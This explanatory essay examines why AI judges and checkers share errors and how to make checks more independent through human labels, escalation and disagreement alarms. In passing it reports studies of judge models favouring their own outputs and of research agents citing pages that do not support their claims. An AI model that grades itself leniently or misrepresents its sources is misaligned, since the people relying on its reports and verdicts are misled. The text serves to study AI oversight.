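Shared errors distort scores when a judge model grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the judge answers 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 right, 55 of them among the judge's 80 and 5 among the other 20, so both models get 15 questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to a third of these, as expected by chance, the judge approves 55 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the total of 60 happens to be correct. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of them, the judge approves 64. The judge also rejects the five answers that only the weaker model got right. For the same reason, a perfect model would score only 80.

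Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of similarity more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the researchers adjusted for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does. They defined chance agreement as how often two unrelated models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared and spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. The score uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

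Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Some of this was deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge tend to be good themselves, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and marks remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

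Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. The researchers could not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

### Nine judges that count as two

Even if two models overlap this much, a larger panel might help. Kohli tested this with nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, natural language inference, each judge labelled 1,000 pairs of statements as support, contradiction or neither. Contradiction checkers perform the same task. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

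To express how much independent information a panel provides, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. Averaging the errors of k independent judges divides the variance by k. If the errors have an average correlation of φ, the average varies more, by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The panel is then as steady as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of this kind can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

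Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI uses the same three labels as the first set, MNLI. In AlphaNLI, a judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, it chooses the better of two chatbot responses.

| Test | Panel's majority right | Best single judge right | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
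| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

If the nine judges had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the panel would have got about 94% of the MNLI items right. It actually got 72.0%, only 0.2 percentage points more than its best member, and on the other sets it did worse than its best member. Comparing a panel with its best member is slightly unfair to the panel, because a user may not have the labelled examples needed to identify that judge. The average member got about 67.5% of the MNLI items right, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random would on average.

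The judges were right more often when they all agreed, but they still made some errors together. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right for 290 of them, or 90.9%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. If the judges had been independent, only about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong, rather than one in 11.

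Mixing developers made little difference. Judges' errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than across families, and the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined different developers: Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result. Having the judges reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

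#### How far the result applies

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but this ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main reason the judges' errors overlap. A third of the items came from those with the most human disagreement and another third from the middle range. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and even on those the panel had only 2.67 effective judges. On the rest, it isn't always clear that a judge who differs from the majority is wrong. An ordinary contradiction, such as the clinic newsletter's two claims about closures, should be easier to judge.

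Kohli estimated that panels of people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective members on the three inference tests, which makes people look much more independent than models. But the comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answers. If a hundred people all misread a sentence in the same way, their shared answer would count as correct.

A panel with a low effective number can also still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to label product information for online shops, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of judge and instructions. It got only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Family did matter in this study, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

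On some tasks, models rarely give the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had models from four developers solve problems separately and counted how often they all gave the same wrong answer. They never did so on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, though by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 5%. They did so on 4% of a set of olympiad problems, 3% of the science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

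An answer to a competition problem can be almost any number, so unrelated errors rarely produce the same wrong answer. Liu attributes the high rate of matching wrong answers on MMLU-Pro to its multiple-choice format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. The format can't be the whole explanation, because four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only about once in 730 attempts.

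Wrong answers are even more likely to match by coincidence with the labels AI checkers use than with ten options. If the only verdicts are "biased" and "not biased", two checkers that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer.

### Judges with a different design

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether judges that work differently fail on different texts. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The others were fast, inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which reason before answering. All of them judged the same essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against the same criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with people's.

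Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of graded ratings, 84 in all. Three language-model judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers expected some repetition, because two judges that generally mark low will often give the same low mark. To allow for this, they checked how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and correct mark. From this, they expected 50.3% of verdicts to repeat the error. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% observed and 47.9% expected.

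More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. So a user who asks the language models to check Jev's most confident verdicts will rarely learn that a verdict is wrong.

The exception was ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. The language models repeated the Decider's wrong marks there no more often than expected, but all 36 of their verdicts on its confident errors were also wrong, often by a wider margin.

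As in Kohli's study, many of these items were contested. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that some raters followed conventions that the judges' instructions didn't mention. For instance, raters may have given top marks to good but imperfect essays, while a judge that read "native-like" literally would mark them down. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did on average. If the judges all read vague instructions literally, they could produce that pattern without sharing any gap in knowledge.

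### Whether models favour their own text

The writer and the grader are most alike when they are the same model. People often use one model for both jobs, and early studies found that models preferred their own text.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose the better of two summaries without being told who wrote them. If two models applied the same standard, the chances they gave their own summaries of being better would add up to 100%. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 70% chance against Llama 2's, Llama 2 would give its own 30%. For every pair of models, the total was more than 100%, so at least one model in each pair must have favoured its own summaries.

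The researchers also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name in one of the two collections of articles, but not clearly in the other.

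#### When the judge's own answer really is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and computer code, where they could check which answer was correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the times it chose its own.

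But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, a judge might compare its own answers with another model's on 1,000 problems where exactly one of the two is right, and its own might be right on 900. If it chooses its own answer on 880 of those and on 86 of the other 100, then 91% of its votes for itself are correct. Yet it recognises at most 14 of its 100 mistakes, and the purpose of the check is to find those mistakes.

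When writing has no correct answer, researchers need another standard of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold judgment" of each response from the score the judge gives its own work. The gold judgments came from three other language models, so an error that all the models share would count as quality.

#### When the judge would have been wrong anyway

When a judge model votes for its own wrong answer, it may be favouring itself. But if it couldn't solve the problem, it might also fail to recognise the right solution, regardless of who wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these two possibilities by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question.

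On factual questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 46.8% chance of being better than the alternative, and other models' wrong answers about 39.5%. Only the 7.3-point difference can come from the answer being its own. Across nine sets of tasks and 16 models, this comparison removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

What remained was still considerable for some models. On the same factual questions, the excess was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summary test, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were harder on their own inferior summaries than on other models'. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so that result depends on yet another model's judgment.)

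Roytburg and colleagues' result is less reassuring than it sounds for anyone choosing a judge, since the judges still chose wrong answers. They did so mostly because they failed to detect the errors, and a judge from another company will fix that only if it can detect them.

#### The effect of a label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and then all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale. The researchers had written every ingredient themselves, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing.

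Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The judges' overall preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

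The researchers then told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. Selections labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, whoever had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. A clinic that tells its chatbot "check the newsletter you just wrote" may therefore get a more generous review than one that submits the text without comment. The selections contained no prose, so this test doesn't rule out a preference for familiar phrasing in ordinary writing.

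In recent models, self-preference thus seems to be a smaller problem than the early studies suggested, and ordinary shared errors seem to be a larger one. A judge can also favor an answer because of its greater length or its place in the order, whoever wrote it.

### Where the shared errors come from

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation. All the large developers train on much of the public internet, so all their models can learn a false claim that many websites repeat. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes overlapping data, similar feedback training and similar architecture as explanations for correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But forecasts are a poor test because when an event that seemed unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so high correlations don't require any shared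 training.

Similar methods probably add to the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards shared mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it. Models are also trained on one another's output. The code for training the Decider uses an OpenAI model to label artificial examples, and a closely related model was one of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors. This can't explain the overlap with Jev, whose training data is secret.

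Some answers counted as shared errors are actually correct, because the answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, the test on which Liu later found many unanimous mistakes. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong. In six of these, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Bradley calls such cases exceptional, and they are a tiny part of a test with more than 12,000 questions. The models' answers varied more on most of the 160 questions that all 37 missed.

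Faulty labels in an answer key can distort results more when models are accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on two out of 100 questions, and the models answer both correctly. A model that scores 50% has 50 recorded errors, and the key caused 4% of them. A model that scores 95% has only five, and the key caused 40% of them. Two models that each score 95% will therefore seem to share at least two of their five recorded errors, even though both answered those questions correctly. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

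Correcting the labels does have this kind of effect. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether programs can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, and scored the same predictions against successively better labels. The last round of corrections alone raised the language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points, but it raised the scores of systems trained specifically for the task by no more than 0.7 points.

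None of these explanations accounts for all of the overlap. Ambiguous items and faulty labels make models look more alike than they are, but Kohli's judges still overlapped heavily on items where most people agreed. Much of the rest must be real shared mistakes, and these studies can't show how many come from training data and how many from training methods. When several models unanimously contradict a label, a person has to look at the item to find out whether the models or the label is wrong.

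### Which check is most exposed

Authorship detection partly depends on models being alike, because perplexity scoring relies on one model being able to predict another's words. But detectors can also wrongly flag the same texts. In the 2023 test on TOEFL essays, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, while seven independent detectors with the same average false-positive rate would have agreed on no more than three. A student who checks a flagged essay with a similar detector may therefore get the same wrong result. Testers can at least measure this overlap using texts whose origin they know.

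The most direct evidence of shared errors concerns contradictions. Kohli's panel had 1.85 effective judges on pairs that people had labelled contradictions, fewer than on pairs with either of the other labels. The judges also shared false alarms. When all nine were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. Missed contradictions are more dangerous than false alarms. A reader can dismiss a false alarm by rereading two sentences, but has no reason to look for a contradiction that every checker missed.

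Of the three checks, bias checking is probably the most vulnerable to shared errors. This is more a judgment about how the check works than a measured result, because the studies of shared errors mostly used other tasks. A bias judge has to detect that something is wrong with a sentence, without a hidden fact to recover or a second statement to compare. A model trained on the same sort of text as the writer may also treat the sentence as ordinary. Rao and Callison-Burch found that model judges agreed with one another more than with people on every set of graded ratings, and the criteria for those ratings resemble a bias rubric more than arithmetic.

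If a chatbot wrote that a clinic's older patients are "naturally slow" and three other models approved the sentence, the output of all four models would suggest that the sentence is fair. The patients might still disagree, but the clinic would have no evidence of their reaction.

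## What makes an AI check more independent

Asking a fourth model about that sentence would add little. Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and established ways of weighting their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine judges with unrelated errors. The clinic would learn much more by asking 50 of its older patients. Most of the effective remedies add information that the models didn't produce, such as people's labels, a cited page or a record of how someone wrote a text.

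### Correcting the total with human labels

A company that uses an AI judge can have people label a small random sample of the same texts, measure how far off the judge is on that sample, and adjust the judge's total to match. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all texts + (people's rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose an AI judge flags 8% of a chatbot's 10,000 answers as biased. In a sample of 500 answers, people flag 11% and the judge flags 7%. The judge's rate is 4 percentage points too low on the sample, so adding 4 points to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 12%. The judge flagged a smaller share of the sample than of the full set, so the sample probably contained slightly fewer biased answers than usual. The corrected estimate allows for this, which makes it a better choice than the 11%.

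The judge also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose people and the judge both flagged 28 of the 500 answers, people alone flagged another 27, and the judge alone flagged another 7. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the company would need about 700 human labels to get the same precision. The uncorrected 8% looks far more precise, with a margin of only half a point either way, but that margin doesn't include the judge's bias.

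This correction works whatever the cause of the judge's mistakes, even when every other model would make the same ones. But it corrects only the total. In this example the judge misses about half of the biased answers, and the company still doesn't know which ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* instead corrects the total using the judge's detection rate and false-positive rate, much like the earlier formula for the true share of AI-written articles. In the example, this correction gives 13%, well within the margin of error of the first estimate. The margin of error has to include the uncertainty from both samples, because the judge's error rates are also estimates, based on a few hundred labels.

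Correcting for a suspected cause is riskier. AI judges often prefer long answers, so a company might decide to subtract the effect of length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), this made the judge worse at picking out the best summaries in a machine-written set, because people had also given the longer summaries higher scores. The adjustment helped on another set, where people's labels didn't favour length.

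#### How many labels a judge can save

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) considered a judge that marks a model's answers right or wrong. They proved that if the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers are, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed to evaluate the model by more than half, however many answers the judge marks.

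The limit comes from ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. With the best possible correction, each human label is worth at most this many labels:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

When the judge is no more accurate than the model, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so each label used with the judge is worth at most two without it. As a rough illustration, if a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and a judge grades 95 of the 100 correctly, the judge makes five mistakes, as many as the wrong answers it is supposed to count.

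In practice the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges on a broad set of multiple-choice questions and a set of chatbot conversations. With yes-or-no marks, one label combined with the judge's marks was worth more than two labels alone only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This is a problem for AI developers, who most want help judging their newest models, which may well be better than any available judge.

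If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it checks, each label could in theory be as useful as four labels without the judge. The method is therefore more useful for tasks that are easier to check than to do, which may include confirming that two sentences contradict each other.

An AI judge's scores still need correction even when it usually agrees with people. If it agrees with them on 90% of verdicts, the other 10% could all be too generous to one model and all too harsh to another. Two models whose true scores differ by 20 points could then get the same score.

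### Sending uncertain cases to people

Correcting a total doesn't help someone who needs the right verdict on one text. For that, an AI judge could decide only the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. Choosing the confidence threshold is difficult because language models tend to be overconfident.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2025) choose the confidence cut-off using about 500 cases people have already labelled. They start with a very high cut-off and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above the cut-off and calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. They stop before that figure exceeds the user's limit.

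For example, a user might accept disagreement on up to 10% of cases. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 labelled cases above the threshold, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 9%, with 90% confidence, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is only 8%, but the true rate could be as high as about 11% at the same confidence level, so the threshold fails.

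The method also needs a good measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with different examples of people's judgments to imitate, and average the probabilities it gives to each verdict. Cheap models judge first, and cases where their confidence is too low go to stronger models. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a person can take over.

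In a test on real chatbot conversations, AI judges had to choose the better of two answers and agree with people at least 85% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs. When the researchers accepted only the verdicts to which GPT-4 gave a probability of at least 85%, it judged 95% of the pairs but almost never reached the target. The researchers' own method judged 63% of the pairs and reached the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. People also disagreed with one another more often about the pairs this method left unjudged, which suggests that many of those pairs were harder.

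#### Why shared errors get through

If an AI check sends only its low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model, its confident mistakes never get reviewed. Even if a stronger model did review them, it might make the same mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, three language models repeated 96% of another judge's most confident errors.

The guarantee covers average agreement, so the remaining errors may be concentrated in one kind of text. If a clinic's judge handles 6,000 sentences with 90% agreement, it could be wrong about 600 of them, including every unfair remark about older patients. Such mistakes in the labelled sample are counted when the threshold is set, but this doesn't show which verdicts on new texts are wrong. The clinic would need people to read a random sample of the confident verdicts too.

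A company shouldn't assume that an AI judge will abstain when it is unsure just because it is allowed to. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall. Two of the models that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The researchers ran the models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so other settings might give different results.

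### Looking beyond the text

The judges discussed so far reach a verdict from whatever they are given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer ones that carry out explicit checks first. For example, a judge can't tell from the clinic's newsletter alone whether the clinic opened in 2019, but it can find out by looking up the opening notice.

Calculation is the simplest case. If the newsletter reports that appointments rose 40%, from 400 to 520, a one-line program will calculate the correct increase, 30%. The program has no training data, and the sentence's wording doesn't affect its result, so it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. But something still has to find the numbers in the text and choose the right formula. If a model does that and misreads 520 as 560, the program will confirm the 40%.

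#### Checking citations

Links are a harder case, because a page can be real and relevant without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research agents, AI systems that search the web and write reports with links to their sources. The researchers gave 14 models research questions from a set of 130. An ordinary program then split each report into claims, matched every claim with its link and fetched the page. The researchers checked whether the link worked, the page was on topic, and the page supported the claim.

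| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore usually be reassured, often wrongly. When Onweller and colleagues let the agent search more, by raising its limit from 2 actions to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though the links still worked and were still on topic.

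These models are no longer the newest. An unsupported claim also isn't necessarily false, because the check failed any claim that the page contradicted, didn't mention or left uncertain. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, which would count against a model if the link was meant for only the last sentence.

The study also shows how hard it is to remove models from the check entirely. Fetching the page doesn't depend on a model, but a language model decided whether the page supported the claim. The researchers calibrated that model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments. If people found 10 mistakes in 100 judgments, the true error rate could be from about 5% to 18%. Still, a model that works from the page has far fewer ways to make a mistake than one that relies on memory, and a person can check its answer in a minute.

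#### Drafts and logs

An authorship check can use a record of the writing process as outside evidence. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot and the researchers kept the conversations. The researchers scored how much of each submission matched one of the chatbot's replies word for word, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (an exact copy). Writers averaged 0.978 without a warning and 0.953 when the researchers had warned them that detection software would read their work.

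The log contains the sentences the writer copied, so it can support a more specific finding than any detector could. A low score is much less informative, because the writer may never have used the chatbot or may have reworded everything it wrote. Outside an experiment, she could also have used a different chatbot that nobody was logging.

### Asking people to read

People can judge a text without a log, and some are very good at it. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge 300 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI models given the same headlines. Russell and Karpinska also worked on the later study of AI in newspapers. Five of the readers often used AI for writing or editing. By majority vote, these five mistook one AI article for human writing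 and flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI. By the rule of three, the vote's false-positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

Four other readers, who rarely or never used AI for writing, did no better than chance, flagging slightly more than half of the AI articles and about half of the human ones. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the experienced readers' 4.4.

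Even the experienced readers could do badly on their own. The hardest 60 articles included 30 by OpenAI's o1-pro, which had been told to avoid the signs the readers looked for. One reader missed all 30, apparently because they took contractions and slang as signs of human writing. Another caught 27 but also wrongly flagged 7 of the 30 human-written ones. The five readers' majority vote was right on all 60 because they relied on different clues and made their mistakes on different articles. Panels of language models mostly lack this advantage.

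Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per article, about 370 times what Desai and colleagues paid to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge a document. The test also covered only short American non-fiction and models from 2024. The readers weren't fully independent of detectors, either. Over half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, and many mentioned sentence structure, so the readers had learned to recognise the style of AI assistants, much as a trained classifier does. Both might therefore wrongly flag a person who naturally writes in that style.

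Most people who read for a living aren't looking for AI. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* describes a study at the University of Reading in which researchers slipped ChatGPT's exam answers in among students' work. Markers almost never flagged these answers and graded them as high as the students' or higher. The guide suggests that markers may hesitate to report a suspicion they can't verify.

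#### Readers who have already seen the score

A person who reviews a flag adds little if she simply accepts it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and earlier research found that people with an automated aid check less themselves. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* warns that a figure such as "AI content: 87%" looks precise enough to anchor a teacher's judgment before she reads the essay closely, even if she knows that detectors make mistakes.

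People can trust software too much, but they can also distrust software that performs better than they do. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) discusses both tendencies. Because either is possible, knowing that a reviewer saw a score isn't enough to predict her error.

Labels affect how readers judge a text. In an experiment on literary style, Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that people favoured texts labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points. They treated the same features as strengths under one label and weaknesses under the other. AI models favoured texts labelled as human by 34.3 points. The experiment tested judgments of quality, not authorship, but it is a good reason to hide a detector's score from any second reviewer, human or machine, until that reviewer has recorded a verdict.

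A tool is more helpful if it gives the reviewer evidence to verify. CLAIRE's flags were wrong almost half the time, yet Wikipedia editors found more inconsistencies with it because they could read the conflicting passages for themselves. A teacher who gets only a percentage from an AI-text detector has no such evidence to check.

### Disagreement as an alarm

Comparing two AI judges can reveal a problem even if nobody knows the right answers. If one judge calls a sentence biased and the other doesn't, and the question has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses such disagreements to test whether two judges can both be as accurate as their user requires.

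Suppose a clinic wants each of two judges to be right about at least 90 of 100 sentences. Together they could then make at most 20 mistakes. If they disagree about 30 sentences, at least one of them is wrong about each, so they have made at least 30 mistakes. The clinic then knows, without labelling any sentences, that at least one judge has failed the requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel's version handles stricter requirements, such as being right more than half the time on every type of answer. A program goes through every possible mix of correct answers and checks whether both judges could meet the requirement. If they couldn't under any mix, the alarm goes off. He demonstrated the alarm on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, with GPT-4 and a group of people as the two judges. It correctly showed that at least one of them had not met the requirement.

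Disagreement between two AI judges doesn't show which one is wrong, or whether the question lacks a clear answer. When judges check for bias, for example, they may disagree because the rubric is vague.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. If the clinic's judges disagree about only five sentences, both could be excellent, or both could be wrong about the same 40. The more their errors overlap, the less often they disagree, so looking for disagreements is least likely to catch the shared mistakes that matter most. It takes little effort and finds sentences worth a person's time, but people also need to check some of the sentences on which the judges agree.

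### Testing a checker on local texts

An organisation can combine several of these methods to test a checker before relying on it, and should first write down what counts as a correct flag and what will happen to a flagged text.

The test texts should be of the kind the organisation handles. To test authorship detection, a school could use essays written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and new ones that staff write, polish or generate as its students are likely to. To test contradiction detection, a company could use both documents with planted errors and unaltered ones, as Bianchi and colleagues did.

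People should label the texts before they see the tool's verdicts. Using a model's labels to fill gaps makes the check less independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own tests, where people scored 15 of 54 cases and a model labelled the other 39. Its results therefore mostly measure how well an AI judge agrees with another model.

Bias and contradictions are usually rare, so a small random sample may contain hardly any. Sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately is more efficient. For example, if a bias checker flags 400 of a clinic's 10,000 sentences, people who can't see the flags could read 200 of the flagged sentences and 600 of the others.

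| | Sentences | Read by people | Biased among those read | Estimated biased in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 600 | 6 | 96 |

The checker's precision is 120 out of 200, or 60%. It catches an estimated 240 of 336 biased sentences, a detection rate of 71%. The detection rate is uncertain because it depends on only six missed sentences. Sampling error alone could put the true number of misses anywhere from about 35 to 210, and the detection rate between 53% and 87%. Reading more unflagged sentences would narrow these ranges and help the clinic discover mistakes that all its models share.

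If the organisation sets its own threshold, it should choose it using one set of texts and measure the errors on another. Both sets need to be large enough. Russell and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of 40 human articles, so the threshold depended on two articles.

Agreement among people is a useful standard for judging an AI checker. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine and got an average kappa of 0.71. Their best model scored 0.69 against the physicians' majority, so it was about as good as another physician on this measure. But an average like this can hide favouritism. Four of the five models that marked their own answers rated them 8 to 16 points higher than models from other families did. A company that compares several chatbots should therefore check its judge's errors separately for each one.

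The organisation can also use the same labelled texts to test whether a second checker is worth buying. The second checker's value depends on how many of the first one's mistakes it catches. A less accurate tool may catch more of them than a more accurate one if it fails on different texts from the first checker.

The results apply only to the version and kind of text tested. Jung and colleagues found that their thresholds still worked when the chatbots being judged were different from those in the labelled sample, but both groups came from the same collection of conversations. A school that switches to a new version of its detector, or uses it on lab reports instead of essays, should repeat at least a smaller test.
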